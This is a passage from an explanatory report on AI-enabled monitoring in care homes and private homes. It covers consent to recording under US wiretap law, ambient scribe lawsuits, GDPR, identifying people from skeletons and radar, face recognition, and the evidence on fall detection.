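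If Dina brings her five-year-old grandson, he can neither read the sign nor consent. His parents could decide for him, but they are at home and may not know about the monitor.

The sign is still useful as a warning. Dina can talk about her garden in the room and save the conversation about Bea's will for a bench outside. She can do that only if she knows the device picks up speech, which is a good reason to put the word "microphone" on the sign.

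### Turning the device off for a visit

Illinois partly addresses confidential visits. On the state's consent form, the resident or roommate can require the device to be off during visits from a spiritual adviser, ombudsman, attorney, financial planner, intimate partner or any other visitor. They can also ask at any time for the device to be turned off or its lens blocked. If Bea has the device turned off on Sundays, it won't record Dina.

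Dina has no such right. Under the Act as amended by the Illinois General Assembly, anyone who knowingly obstructs a monitor without permission commits a misdemeanour, so she could in principle face a criminal charge for hanging her coat over the lens. If Bea asks her to do it, it is unclear, as it is under Minnesota's wording, whether a roommate's permission counts. Adding "or roommate" to the rule would make clear that it does.

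As a general rule, the choice to switch the monitor off should probably belong to the people who live in the room. Visitors have some claim to it too, since half of the conversation is theirs, but a nephew who visits Anna to press her for money would switch the monitor off every time. An ombudsman should be an exception and be able to switch it off, because a resident who is afraid of the installer may not dare to ask for that.

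Using the right can also reveal the meeting it is meant to keep private. If Anna's daughter controls the monitor from her phone, Anna must ask her to turn it off, or an aide must unplug it. The daughter may notice either way, and if the footage shows a stranger with a briefcase and then stops for an hour, she may guess that Anna met with a lawyer. If the meeting is about the daughter's conduct, Anna and the lawyer would do better to use another room.

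### Why the law treats sound differently from pictures

The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intentionally use a device to intercept a private spoken conversation. Intercepting a conversation means acquiring its contents. Video without sound of Bea and Dina shows that they talked but not what they said, so it generally falls outside the Act, although a hidden camera may break other privacy laws.

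The difference is partly due to Congress's concern with telephone taps and concealed microphones, but recorded speech can also reveal more private information than silent video. Anna's daughter can learn from silent video that Dina came on Sunday and stayed an hour. If the monitor also records sound, she may learn that Bea has cancer and has cut her son out of her will. A curtain between the beds blocks the picture but hardly affects the sound.

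People can object to being filmed too, but the American distinction between sound and pictures leaves few limits on a silent camera. Quebec's Civil Code, which the CDPDJ quotes, lists capturing a person's image or voice in a private place as a possible invasion of privacy. That seems closer to how most visitors would think about recording.

Under the Wiretap Act, a person may record a conversation if she takes part in it or if one participant has agreed beforehand. This rule, called one-party consent, doesn't cover recordings made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states have a similar rule, but others require all-party consent, meaning that everyone in a private conversation must agree.

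Lists of the states that require every party's consent to recording vary because some states have different rules for different kinds of conversation. Miner's *Senior Living Gets AI That Records Residents in October*, a blog post on the American senior living industry, names twelve: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Washington. But Miner also explains that Connecticut's criminal law requires only one party's consent when people talk face to face, so Connecticut arguably doesn't belong on the list for a conversation in Anna's room. In Maryland, unlawful recording is a felony that carries up to five years in prison, and the person recorded can sue for $100 a day or $1,000, whichever is more.

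### Who is a party when Bea and Dina talk

Suppose Dina is talking with Bea on Bea's bed while Anna sleeps, and the monitor is sending sound to Anna's daughter in another city. The daughter owns the device and may be listening, but neither she nor Anna is taking part in the conversation. One-party consent therefore doesn't help the daughter unless Bea or Dina has agreed.

If Bea signed a form that allows sound, her consent is enough under federal law and in a one-party state, and Dina's is not needed. If Bea refused sound, or nobody asked her, the recording probably breaks federal law. The Act covers only intentional interception, so the daughter could reply that she meant to record only Anna. That defense seems weak, since anyone who leaves a microphone running in a two-bed room knows that it will pick up sound from the other bed.

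If Anna wakes up and joins in, she becomes a party, and her own valid consent would satisfy the one-party rule for that conversation. If she lacks capacity, her daughter would have to consent for her. Some courts let parents consent for a child under 18, including a federal appeals court in *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), which involved a 14-year-old. But it is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to an adult with dementia, and Washington's monitoring rules require a court order before a representative can consent to audio. It is also unclear whether Anna is a party if she is awake and listening but says nothing.

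In an all-party state Dina must agree too, and the installer will probably point to the sign on the door as evidence that she did. Federal courts accept implied consent to recording, but only when the circumstances show that the person actually knew about it. In *Griggs-Ryan v. Smith* (1990), a landlady had repeatedly told a tenant that she recorded all incoming calls, and the court held that he had consented by using the line. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), another appeals court held that an employee does not consent merely because she knows her employer can monitor calls.

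On that reasoning, a notice at the main entrance that some rooms may be monitored is poor evidence of Dina's consent. The sign on Anna's door is better evidence, and would be much better if it mentioned sound. Whether a sign is enough may also depend on the state. Illinois prohibits only surreptitious recording, so a visible device with a sign on the door is probably lawful there even if Dina never agreed. In Washington, one party can obtain the others' consent by announcing the recording, but the announcement must itself be recorded, and a printed sign can't easily meet that condition.

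A family can't safely assume that Bea and Dina's conversation is unprotected just because they are talking in a shared room where an aide may walk in at any moment. Federal law protects speech only if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it, and courts decide this on the facts of each case. Dina can expect Carl to overhear a sentence or two without expecting a distant relative to keep a recording of the whole conversation.

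Following a state's monitoring law may not be enough either. Texas gives the installer a defence against state interception charges, but a state can't waive the federal Act. The safest course for Anna's daughter is to buy a monitor without a microphone. If she needs sound because she suspects abuse, she should get Bea's written agreement and have the device turned off for visits.

### Always-on microphones in a client's home

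Some home-care agencies use microphones instead of cameras. Sensi.AI, for example, sells agencies small devices that listen around the clock in a client's home, with software that picks out signs of falls, distress or changes in health. A client may well prefer this to a camera in her bedroom, but it intrudes more on her visitors.

Suppose Anna still lived in her own house and had agreed to such a device in the kitchen. In a one-party state, her consent covers the recording when she talks to a friend there. If she goes upstairs for a nap and two friends keep talking at the table, nobody in the conversation has agreed to be recorded. Electronic monitoring laws don't apply in private houses, so no sign is required. The friends will know about the microphone only if Anna remembers to mention it, and an agency whose clients often have dementia shouldn't depend on that.

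The agency could argue that its software listens for a thud or a cry and ignores conversation. That argument is fairly good if the sound is analysed on the device and discarded at once, because nobody acquires what the friends said. It largely fails if the device sends audio clips to a company.

The company that supplies a monitor may itself count as an eavesdropper. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let a customer's claims proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had answered her call to a pizza restaurant. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), some judges treat a supplier as an extension of the business that uses it, like a tape recorder. Others, including the judge in this case, ask whether the supplier is capable of using the data for its own purposes. The ruling came early in the case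 and did not find ConverseNow liable. But if other courts follow it, the maker of a care monitor could need visitors' consent even when the family already has it, at least under California law.

### AI tools that take notes

Care staff have also begun to use AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, which record a conversation and draft a clinical note from it. Unlike an always-on microphone, a scribe starts when a member of staff switches it on, so staff can ask everyone present for consent before they do.

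PointClickCare (2026), which sells electronic records to care homes, announced such a tool, Vox Advantage, on 12 August 2026. It records care conversations through an app on an Apple or Android phone and, once staff approve the notes, writes them directly into the resident's record. The company planned to put it on general sale in October. PointClickCare reports that nurses spend nearly 23 percent of a 12-hour shift on electronic records, so the tool could let them give residents considerably more attention.

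PointClickCare's announcement says the product "builds consent into every session" but does not explain whose consent, or how staff obtain it. A clinic room usually has two people in it, but in Anna's room, a nurse might ask Anna and start recording while Dina and Bea are talking on the other side of the curtain. The nurse is a party to her own conversation with Anna, but not to theirs. Miner points out that a relative might also arrive halfway through, and in an all-party state she would have to agree too. Staff approve the finished note only after the phone has recorded everyone, so their approval does not solve the consent problem. Miner reports that Maryland's health care bar has advised providers to obtain documented consent and warned that a posted notice is likely to not be enough.

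England has a national rule on ambient scribes, set out in NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Under it, staff don't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe for her own care, and can rely on implied consent. However, they must tell her at the start of the session, and they can't use the scribe if she objects. The data protection regulator helped to develop the guidance, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

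This is called implied consent, but it protects the patient better than most door signs protect visitors, because her answer decides whether the recording happens. Staff are supposed to explain how an objection might affect her care, for instance by leaving them less time to talk to her, and some patients will feel pressed not to object. The suggested explanation includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes.

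The guidance offers Dina much less. It advises staff to consider leaving out information that a patient gives about somebody else, but it doesn't appear to include a separate step for a friend or relative who is speaking in the room. A nurse could add that step in three seconds by asking, "Is everyone happy for me to record this?"

### Lawsuits over recording in health care

In late November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over an AI scribe made by Abridge. KPBS (2025) reports his claim that a clinic recorded his July appointment without telling him, and that he found out by reading his medical notes. He also alleges that the software wrote in patients' charts that they had been told about the recording and had consented. If that is true, a consent record may be weak evidence of consent when the recording software writes it. Saucedo wants damages and a correction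 to his records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

On 8 April 2026, patients brought a similar case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California, under both state and federal wiretap law, TechTarget reports. A class action under Pennsylvania's wiretap law followed in the autumn (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). The law firm Alston & Bird advises providers to check that other people present, such as spouses and caretakers, also know about the recording.

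A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio shows the limits of wiretap law. Ohio requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, so a clinician's agreement would normally be enough. The complaint that Van Alstin describes in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* concentrates on how the recordings were used afterward. The parent who sued alleges that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent to this use. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

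Miner wrote in August 2026 that no court had ruled on the claims against Sharp, Sutter and MemorialCare, and no decision on whether their recordings were legal appears to have been reported by early December. So far, the cases show only what patients object to.

A trial judge in Washington State held in 2026 that a patient had no right to the audio from an AI scribe, because it served an administrative purpose, much like a clinician's handwritten notes. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* calls this one of the first such rulings in the country. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but if a patient can't obtain a recording of her own appointment, a visitor who was merely in the room is even less likely to get one. NHS England, by contrast, tells organisations that patients' right of access covers the audio for as long as the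 organisation keeps it.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) that patients' consent to recording should be separate from the usual paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it. Visitors sign no paperwork, so someone would have to ask for their consent aloud.

### When a private camera comes under European data protection law

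European law focuses on the recorded person's data and mostly doesn't depend on who was a party to the conversation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers images and voices that can identify someone. It exempts an individual's purely personal or household activity, and families may think this household exemption covers any camera they put up.

The leading case is about František Ryneš, a Czech man whose family had suffered several attacks on their house. He fixed a camera under the eaves, which filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. After someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the use of the camera. In December 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover Ryneš's camera. A camera that films even part of a public space points outwards from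 its user's private setting, so its use is not purely personal.

The court noted that data protection law could take account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property, and it did not hold that he had to take the camera down. An installer who loses the exemption can still record, but has to justify the recording and respect other people's rights.

A camera in Anna's own living room would probably stay within the exemption, even if it filmed Dina on the sofa. It's less clear whether the exemption covers a camera in Anna's care home room. The camera may not film the corridor, and the daughter is using it for a family purpose, which both favour the exemption. But the daughter doesn't live there, Bea lives in half of the room, and Carl works in it. That makes it hard to call the room the daughter's private setting, so the exemption probably doesn't apply, although the court didn't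 decide this point in *Ryneš*. A care home or agency that installs a monitor can't use the exemption, because it covers only individuals. The GDPR can also apply to a company that stores a family's recordings, even when the family is exempt.

An English case suggests that sound may again be the greater problem. In *Fairhurst v. Woodard* (2021), a county court judge found that a man's doorbell and cameras had breached his neighbour's data protection rights. She was particularly critical of the audio, which could capture people at a distance who did not know that the devices picked up sound.

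Where the GDPR applies, Dina can ask who is responsible for the monitor, why it records her, who receives the data and how long they keep it. She can demand a copy of the recordings of her, normally within a month, and can object to further recording or ask for deletion. If she gets no proper answer, she can complain to the regulator, and none of these steps requires her to show that she refused at the door.

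These rights have limits. Dina may have to give the times of her visits so that someone can find her in the footage, and her copy must not expose Anna or Bea, who may be half dressed in the background. The installer can refuse to delete a clip needed for a legal claim, and may override Dina's objection for a strong enough reason, such as evidence that somebody is hurting Anna. The footage may also be gone already, since many devices record over it within days. NHS England tells health organisations to pause deletion when a request arrives, but a daughter who runs a monitor from her phone may not know how to do this.

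## What changes when software interprets the room

A plain camera above Anna's bed would record 168 hours a week. Her daughter might look in at bedtime, or go back through one morning's footage after finding a bruise, but nearly all of Carl's work and Dina's visits would go unwatched until the device recorded over them. The people in the room would have some real privacy only because watching the footage is so tedious, not because any law or form provides it.

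Software takes this privacy away by analysing every frame, including the ones that no relative would ever have opened.

### What software can work out about each person

Suppose Carl spends 14 minutes at Anna's bed on a Tuesday morning and nine at Bea's. Anyone could time these visits from the recording, but nobody would do it for six months of mornings. Software that already tracks each person in the room can add up the minutes with almost no extra work. It could show that Carl's time with Anna has fallen by a third since March, or that he is quicker than the weekend aide.

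Maplewood Senior Living put AUGi, a wall-mounted sensor made by Inspiren, in the rooms of 33 memory care residents in New York. Its chief clinical officer, Brian Geyser, told the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living that the system identified individual staff as well as the resident, and logged which staff entered a room, how often, and how much time they spent there. This was an early pilot, so the current product may work differently.

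A system can name people without recognising their faces. August Health, which makes record-keeping software for senior living, sends Inspiren each resident's name and room assignment every day to "tie monitoring activity to the right individual". Inspiren also offers a wearable beacon that helps staff track care time per resident. In a home with both, the system would identify Anna by her bed and Carl by his beacon. Dina has neither, but a log entry such as "visitor at Bea's bed, Sunday, 2:05 to 3:10" identifies her to anyone who knows Bea.

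Once events become text, people can search them. Aegis Living, which runs AUGi in its own communities, keeps a summary of each alert with the time, place, a blurred image and a few words such as "lying on the floor", according to its *Inspirens AUGi Smart Fall Management Technology*. Anna's daughter could type "visitor" into her app and find a year of Sunday visits in a couple of seconds. Text also takes up so little space that a company can keep it long after deleting the video. If the software writes "aide pushes resident" when Carl was catching Anna as she slipped, the error may stay on record after the only footage that could correct it is gone.

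Patterns over weeks can reveal more than a single event. AUGi tracks residents' sleep and behaviour over time and flags changes, which could help Anna a great deal if an infection starts getting her up five times a night. The same tracking would reveal as much about Bea, who may not want Anna's daughter to know how often she goes to the bathroom. If Dina misses three Sundays and then returns walking slowly, the daughter might infer that Dina has been ill. Inspiren's customers describe trends for residents and visit times for staff, but not profiles of visitors, so Dina's case is only a possibility.

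Such inferences can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Carl's visits might be shorter because he is rushing, or because Anna has had a good month and can button her own cardigan. A relative could probably tell which by watching the footage, but may not think to check after reading "average care time down 31 percent."

### Where the data can go next

Secondary use means using recordings or data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Anna's daughter bought the monitor to find out about falls, but a record of everything that happens in a room is useful to many other people.

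Managers are the best-documented example. At Maplewood, a dashboard used figures on staff visits to give each resident an "intensity score", which Geyser said informed care needs and staffing decisions. That could be good for everyone, since a resident who needs two hours of help a day should have enough staff. Managers could also use the figures to rank aides, although no discipline based on them appears to have been reported at Maplewood.

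The Minnesota Statutes give any employee facing discipline over evidence from a family's monitor the right to see that evidence in order to defend themselves. This right would work well if a manager used a clip against Carl in Minnesota. If the evidence were a ranking drawn from six months of timings, Carl would also need the timings and some account of how the software produced them, and it is unclear whether the right extends that far.

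Care data can also affect what residents pay. *Behind the Investment*, by the investment firm Insight Partners, lists "margin improvements from more accurate billing capture" among the benefits that Inspiren's customers reported. Many assisted living homes charge more as a resident needs more help, so a home can use a sensor's record of that help to justify a higher fee. This may be fair if the home provides the care, but a resident who agreed to fall detection would probably like to know that the device could raise her bill. An investor has reasons to emphasise profits, so the firm's account is better evidence of how the product is sold than of what any resident has paid.

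An insurer might want the same logs before paying a long-term care claim, perhaps to check whether a resident needs help with dressing. There seem to be no well-documented cases of insurers seeking logs from in-room monitors for this purpose.

Use in court is much more firmly established, because several legislatures planned for it. Texas courts and agencies may admit recordings from open and covert monitoring under conditions set out in the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Use of Tape or Recording by Agency or Court*. Texas and Illinois both require that nobody has artificially enhanced the recording. A clip that software has sharpened might not meet that condition, and a written summary isn't a recording. A lawyer could still use the summary to decide which of several thousand hours of recordings to request.

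Levy and colleagues explain that Texas law also treats a person who monitors on a resident's behalf as having viewed each recording within 14 days, for the purpose of reporting abuse. Two weeks of continuous footage is 336 hours, which hardly any relative could watch. Software that summarizes the footage makes the duty more realistic, but if it misses an incident, a relative who read every summary carefully may still be treated as having seen the abuse.

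Manufacturers want to use recordings to improve their products. Aegis Living discloses that Inspiren may train its system on de-identified data, which is data stripped of details such as names and faces. Aegis asks residents to sign a consent form but describes no similar step for the aides and visitors whose movements the sensor also picks up. The harm to them is probably small if the data really are anonymous, but it is less clear whether data about how someone moves can be anonymous.

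Police already receive footage from families, as they did from Jackie Hourigan's daughter. They could also use a warrant to get whatever the manufacturer had kept, including recordings of people who had never heard of the company. For care monitors, this seems to be only a possibility so far. The digital rights group EFF has raised a similar concern about doorbells that recognise faces, which it thinks companies could easily repurpose for mass surveillance.

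Relatives may also ask for data that a home collected for its own use. Brock University's *Madalena Liougas and Alisa Grigorovich discuss use of location tracking tools* (2025) describes a study of care homes where residents wore bracelets that tracked their location. Some family members wanted to see the tracking data and expected the homes to share it, but the homes never did. Many also believed that residents had given up their privacy rights by moving in. They were mistaken about the law, but a manager who hears this from enough families may start handing over the data.

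In Minnesota, anyone who shares a recording for a purpose other than residents' health, safety or welfare may be civilly or criminally liable, which is one of the clearer limits on secondary use. Sending clips to a manufacturer to improve its product would be hard to defend under that rule. But the rule covers "a recording or copy of a recording", so it may not cover a table of Carl's visit times that software made from the recording.

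### Does anyone need to consent to a stick figure?

Manufacturers have a reasonable reply to many complaints about cameras. If the screen shows only a stick figure, nobody sees Anna undressed or learns what Dina looks like. Manufacturers argue that a person nobody can see or recognise has lost no privacy and so has nothing to consent to. On this view, the home doesn't need to ask Bea, warn Carl or put up a sign for Dina.

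Showing people as line figures addresses what many of them mind most. Anna would probably much rather her daughter saw a few lines on a screen than a video of Carl washing her. But her daughter can still work out who each figure is without any special software, because only four people regularly use this room. The figure in the bed nearest the monitor is Anna, the one in the other bed is Bea, the one who bends over both beds on weekday mornings is Carl, and the one who sits beside Bea on Sundays is Dina.

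Research on recognising people from their movements matters more where the setting doesn't reveal who someone is. For example, a manager might want to tell Carl from another aide on the same shift, or a company might want to match figures across several rooms.

Stick figures carry a lot of information about identity. *MIRAGE* (2026) cites work in which software identified 40 people from their joint positions alone with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. *MIRAGE* then tests a way of altering the movements to hide who is making them. The strongest attacker, which adapted to the alterations, identified 49.3 percent of the altered clips, while a recogniser trained only on the original movements identified about 10 percent.

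The disguise also made the data less useful. Software trained on ordinary movements recognised only 37 percent of actions once they were disguised, against 76 percent with the best competing method. A care home would be reluctant to accept that loss, because it bought the device to recognise actions such as getting out of bed. *MIRAGE* cautions that "privacy-preserving" in its title "names the goal, not a guarantee".

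A blurred silhouette hides Dina's face but keeps her outline, so it may still show her build, her stoop or her walking frame. *Beyond Gait* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used body outlines from several cameras to identify people while they walked, jumped or waved. Stephen and colleagues describe blurred silhouettes and stick figures as efforts to "partially preserve" patients' privacy, which seems fair.

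Depth sensors can measure a person's height and shape even in the dark, and software can turn those measurements into a moving three-dimensional skeleton. *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026) suggests using such skeletons to identify people whose faces are out of view or badly lit. It presents the data as suitable both for identifying people accurately and for replacing video "without compromising privacy". Both claims can be true only if privacy means hiding what someone looks like. That definition is unlikely to satisfy Carl, whose manager wants to know which aide was in the room at 7:10.

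Radar produces no picture of a face or clothing, and some systems show only a stick person or a dot, as the CQC notes. Wang and colleagues tested whether radar could still identify people from ordinary movements. In a conference room, they recorded 11 volunteers walking about, sitting down, lying down and getting up, with each routine repeated 50 times. From clips lasting about 1.1 seconds, their software picked the right person 70.2 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing.

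These volunteers followed set routines in one room, which is easier for software to interpret than a cramped bedroom with two beds and an aide moving between them, but the software had to choose among 11 people rather than four. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, lists radar systems that handle two to four people at once. Radar can also pass through materials that don't conduct electricity, so the curtain around Bea's bed may give her no protection from it.

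Lying still would help her somewhat, because the radar in Wang and colleagues' study filtered out stationary objects, so a motionless person largely disappeared from the data. But a more sensitive device may pick up her breathing and pulse, and *Individual Identification Using Radar-Measured Respiratory and Heartbeat Features* (2024) explores recognising people by those signals.

Processing on the device is the most promising of these approaches, because the original images never have to leave the room. Han and Wu built a small camera that finds 12 points on the body, discards each image, and sends out only 76 bytes per frame (*StickFigure*, 2026). A hacker who broke into the company's servers would find no video of Anna in bed, because the company never had any.

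The hacker would still find her movements. Han and Wu acknowledge that their protections don't cover the stored skeleton histories. The records are also small enough to keep in full. At ten frames a second, a whole year would take up about 24 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive memory card. The camera is designed mainly for one person, so it might not keep Anna's movements separate from Bea's.

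Han and Wu chose to send skeletons rather than labels such as "sitting" because other software can reuse skeletons for new tasks. That flexibility is useful to engineers, but it also makes secondary use possible. A company could collect skeletons to detect falls this year and run a program on the same files next year to compare how fast the aides work. If the device sent only messages such as "Anna has got out of bed", the company would have almost nothing to reuse.

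Even if a monitor completely hid what people look like, there would still be reasons to ask for their consent. Location bracelets keep no images, yet a care-home manager told researchers at Brock University that some residents had said, "I don't want people to know where I am all the time." The manager wasn't sure what these residents were thinking, but they clearly minded others knowing where they were, whether or not anyone could see them.

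So Bea has a good reason to agree to a monitor that shows her as a stick figure, even if she would refuse a video camera. That doesn't justify using the monitor without asking her, unless it reports almost nothing about her. A device comes close to this if it works out a label about Anna's bed by itself and immediately discards everything else.

### Face recognition and a visitor's own consent

Some home cameras now identify people by name. Familiar Faces, a feature of Amazon's Ring doorbells, can tell the owner who is at the door once the owner has labelled that person. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* reports that the feature is off by default. Ring stores the face data on its servers. It deletes an unnamed profile if the camera hasn't recognised the person for 30 days, and a named profile if it hasn't recognised them for 180 days.

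Those limits would work for a courier who comes once. If Anna's monitor had the same feature, they might do little for Dina, because her visit every Sunday would restart the 30 days.

Face recognition software measures a face, turns the measurements into numbers and compares them with the numbers it has stored. It has to do this for everyone, since it can't identify Dina as a stranger until it has scanned her. An opt-out for visitors has the same problem, because the device would have to recognise Dina in order to leave her out. The best a manufacturer could do is delete the numbers immediately if they don't match anyone who has agreed to be on the list.

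In June 2026 a visitor sued Amazon over Ring's Familiar Faces feature in a proposed class action. The OECD includes the suit in its reports of AI incidents as *Amazon Sued Over Ring Doorbell's AI Facial Recognition and Privacy Violations* (2026). The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* alleges that the feature puts bystanders into a biometric database without their knowledge or consent. It quotes EFF's view that Amazon may keep a person's data for up to six months even if no user has saved her face, whereas Ring gives the period as 30 days. No ruling on these claims appears to have been reported by early December.

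Ring doesn't offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their biometric laws. The complaint cites this as proof that Ring could obey such laws everywhere and chooses not to. It is also good evidence that the laws affect what companies sell. Before collecting a scan of a person's face, a company covered by the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 must tell her in writing why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it, and must get her written release. If she lacks capacity, her legal representative can sign. People can sue companies that violate the Illinois law, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the equivalent law in Texas.

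The Illinois monitoring law gives Dina notice through a door sign. The biometric law protects her much more, because nobody may scan her face unless she signs, and neither Bea nor Anna's daughter can sign for her.

The Illinois law excludes information captured from patients in a health care setting and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under federal health privacy law. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the second exclusion could cover nurses' fingerprints scanned to open medicine cabinets. A nursing home that scanned Carl's face to record when he gave care might use the same defence. It would have much more trouble using that defence for a scan of Dina, who isn't giving or receiving care.

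The law also lists particular measurements, including fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face or hand, but not the way a person walks. A company could therefore need Dina's signature to identify her by her face but not by her stick figure, although both might identify her equally well.

### Features added after the consent form

Suppose Bea agrees in January to a camera that detects falls. In June the manufacturer updates its software, and the same camera starts recognising faces and writing a daily account of what happens in the room, with no change to its hardware or position.

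Manufacturers expect their products to change in this way. UCHealth's *New AI upgrades in hospital rooms will enhance patient care and communication* describes the Colorado hospital group's new bedside system as a platform whose "list of features will inevitably grow". EFF reported in November 2025 that Amazon would not promise to keep Familiar Faces off by default in future. A family could therefore get a new function without choosing it.

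Someone should ask Bea again if a software update lets somebody learn something new about her, sends the data to somebody new or keeps it longer, because her January answer doesn't cover those changes. Anna's daughter could argue that Bea agreed to the camera and knew it filmed her, so a new way of reading the same pictures takes nothing more from her. That argument is convincing for an update that fixes a fault or reduces false alerts, but not for face recognition, since Bea may have agreed precisely because she thought nobody would go through the footage.

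Minnesota's paperwork would not prompt anyone to do so. The state's *Roommate Electronic Monitoring Consent Form* has fields for the device's make and model and for who will have access, and boxes for whether it captures video, captures audio, records or streams. All of those answers could still be accurate after the June update. Bea could write in a condition forbidding face recognition and written summaries, but she would have to think of it herself.

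The workgroup that drafted Minnesota's law anticipated some of this. In 2018, according to the Minnesota Elder Justice Center's record of its discussions, the group mentioned artificial intelligence such as Amazon's Alexa and wanted a definition broad enough for changing technology. The definition it chose depends on capturing sound or video, so it covers a camera that discards its images immediately. But it does not distinguish between a camera that only streams to a phone and one that reports on everyone in the room.

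Older wording leaves larger gaps. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Definitions* describe authorised monitoring as placing a device in a room and "making tapes or recordings" with it. The word "recordings" is broad enough to cover digital video, but a monitor that analyses the picture and sends an alert without recording anything may not count as authorised monitoring. It is then unclear whether Anna has a right to it or Bea has a right to refuse it.

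The Utah Code's *Monitoring device* (2024) excludes from its definition any device that connects to the internet or can transmit data electronically. Levy and colleagues read an earlier version of this rule as forbidding residents to choose such devices, though they accept that it might only leave the devices unregulated. Under the first reading, Anna's daughter is not allowed to use her monitor in Utah. Under the second, she may have no statutory right to it, and Bea loses the protection of the consent rule. The legislature kept the exclusion when it amended the section in 2024, even though offline cameras are increasingly hard to buy.

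Other states regulate how a monitor connects but not how its software analyzes what it records. Levy and colleagues found that New Mexico required encryption for devices that use the internet, and that Louisiana excluded devices connected to the home's own network. Illinois expressly allowed monitors to broadcast but did not allow them to take still photographs. A product that saves a still image with each alert could break that rule, but one that writes a paragraph about Dina's visit would not.

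None of these laws appears to require fresh consent when an update adds a new kind of analysis. Arizona's 2026 statute comes closest to addressing the problem. Homes must report any change in whether they use technology that identifies and follows people in residents' rooms, so if a software update gave a home's sensors this ability and the home used it, the state would have to publish that fact. But a home that had already reported such a system might add much more detailed analysis without reporting anything new. The duty also applies only to homes, not families, so nobody would have to tell Bea, Carl or Dina what Anna's monitor became able to do in June.

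## Whether monitoring makes residents safer

Anna's daughter would probably say that the monitor has to record Bea, Carl and Dina because it keeps her mother safe. That could mean that it deters people from mistreating Anna, exposes mistreatment afterwards, prevents her from falling, or brings help sooner when she falls. The evidence for faster help is fairly good, and footage has exposed abuse in some cases. Nobody has shown convincingly that monitors prevent falls or deter abuse, although families and care homes often buy them for those reasons.

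### Faster help after a fall

A fall that breaks no bones can still do serious harm if the person can't get up. After an hour or more on the floor, an older person may become dehydrated, develop pressure injuries or suffer muscle breakdown. A call button often doesn't help. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, Nickels and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of people over 90. Among those in institutions who had fallen, could not get up and had an alarm, 94 percent did not use it.

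One study followed 66 residents with dementia in six Californian memory care facilities. SafelyYou, a company that sells fall-detection cameras, put cameras without sound in the residents' bedrooms, and some of its employees co-wrote the study. For the first two months, the cameras recorded falls, but staff did not regularly see the footage. For the next four months, staff received the footage every week. For the last four, they also got a phone call as soon as the software detected someone on the floor.

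| Stage | Wait for staff, mean (median) | Time on the floor, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 35.3 minutes (7.6) | 43.2 minutes (23.3) |
| Weekly review of footage | 15.9 minutes (2.4) | 22.9 minutes (11.5) |
| Immediate alerts | 7.0 minutes (2.8) | 13.6 minutes (9.3) |

In the first stage, eight of 26 falls left someone on the floor for more than an hour, compared with none of 141 in the last stage. That difference matters a great deal for someone like Anna, who might not be able to call out.

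But about two thirds of the drop in the average wait came before the software began sending alerts. Managers may have changed the night rounds after watching the clips, or aides may have hurried because they knew someone could see how long they took. This early drop may also be partly chance, because there were so few falls in the first stage and the study had no comparison group without cameras. The immediate alerts seem to have helped mainly by ending the very long waits, since the median wait hardly changed once they began.

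A much larger English evaluation also found faster responses. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, covers about 800 ceiling lamps with cameras and fall-detection software. The regional NHS board bought the lamps with public money for digitising social care and evaluated them with Lancaster University. Nobi, the manufacturer, supplied the fall data.

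Each lamp began in a "learning mode" that recorded falls and staff response times but sent no alerts. Staff took an average of 11 minutes to reach a resident during this period and just under three minutes once the alerts were on. The longest wait was 338 minutes before the alerts and 362 minutes after, so unless the second figure is a recording error, an alert did not guarantee a quick response.

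Residents who experienced both stages spent an average of 36 days in learning mode, when a lamp could detect someone on the floor without alerting anybody. This gave the evaluators a useful baseline, but a family that agreed to the lamp for safety might be shocked to learn that it sent no alerts during that time. The person asking for consent should explain learning mode before the family decides.

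Ambulance call-outs fell by 23 percent, or about 1.5 a month per home, compared with homes that had no lamps. The main reason may be that staff could replay falls, rather than that staff responded faster. Several managers said they used to call an ambulance after any unwitnessed fall if the resident took blood thinners, in case of a head injury. With the lamp, they could see whether the resident had hit her head. That could spare Anna a frightening night in an emergency department, but it relies on care staff reading the images correctly.

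It is less certain that faster help leaves residents healthier. Bayen and colleagues reasonably infer that less time on the floor will lead to fewer complications, but they did not measure this effect.

### Preventing falls

To prevent a fall rather than just detect it, a device has to alert someone when a resident starts to get up, and that person has to reach the resident within seconds. This will often be impossible at night, when one aide may be looking after a whole corridor.

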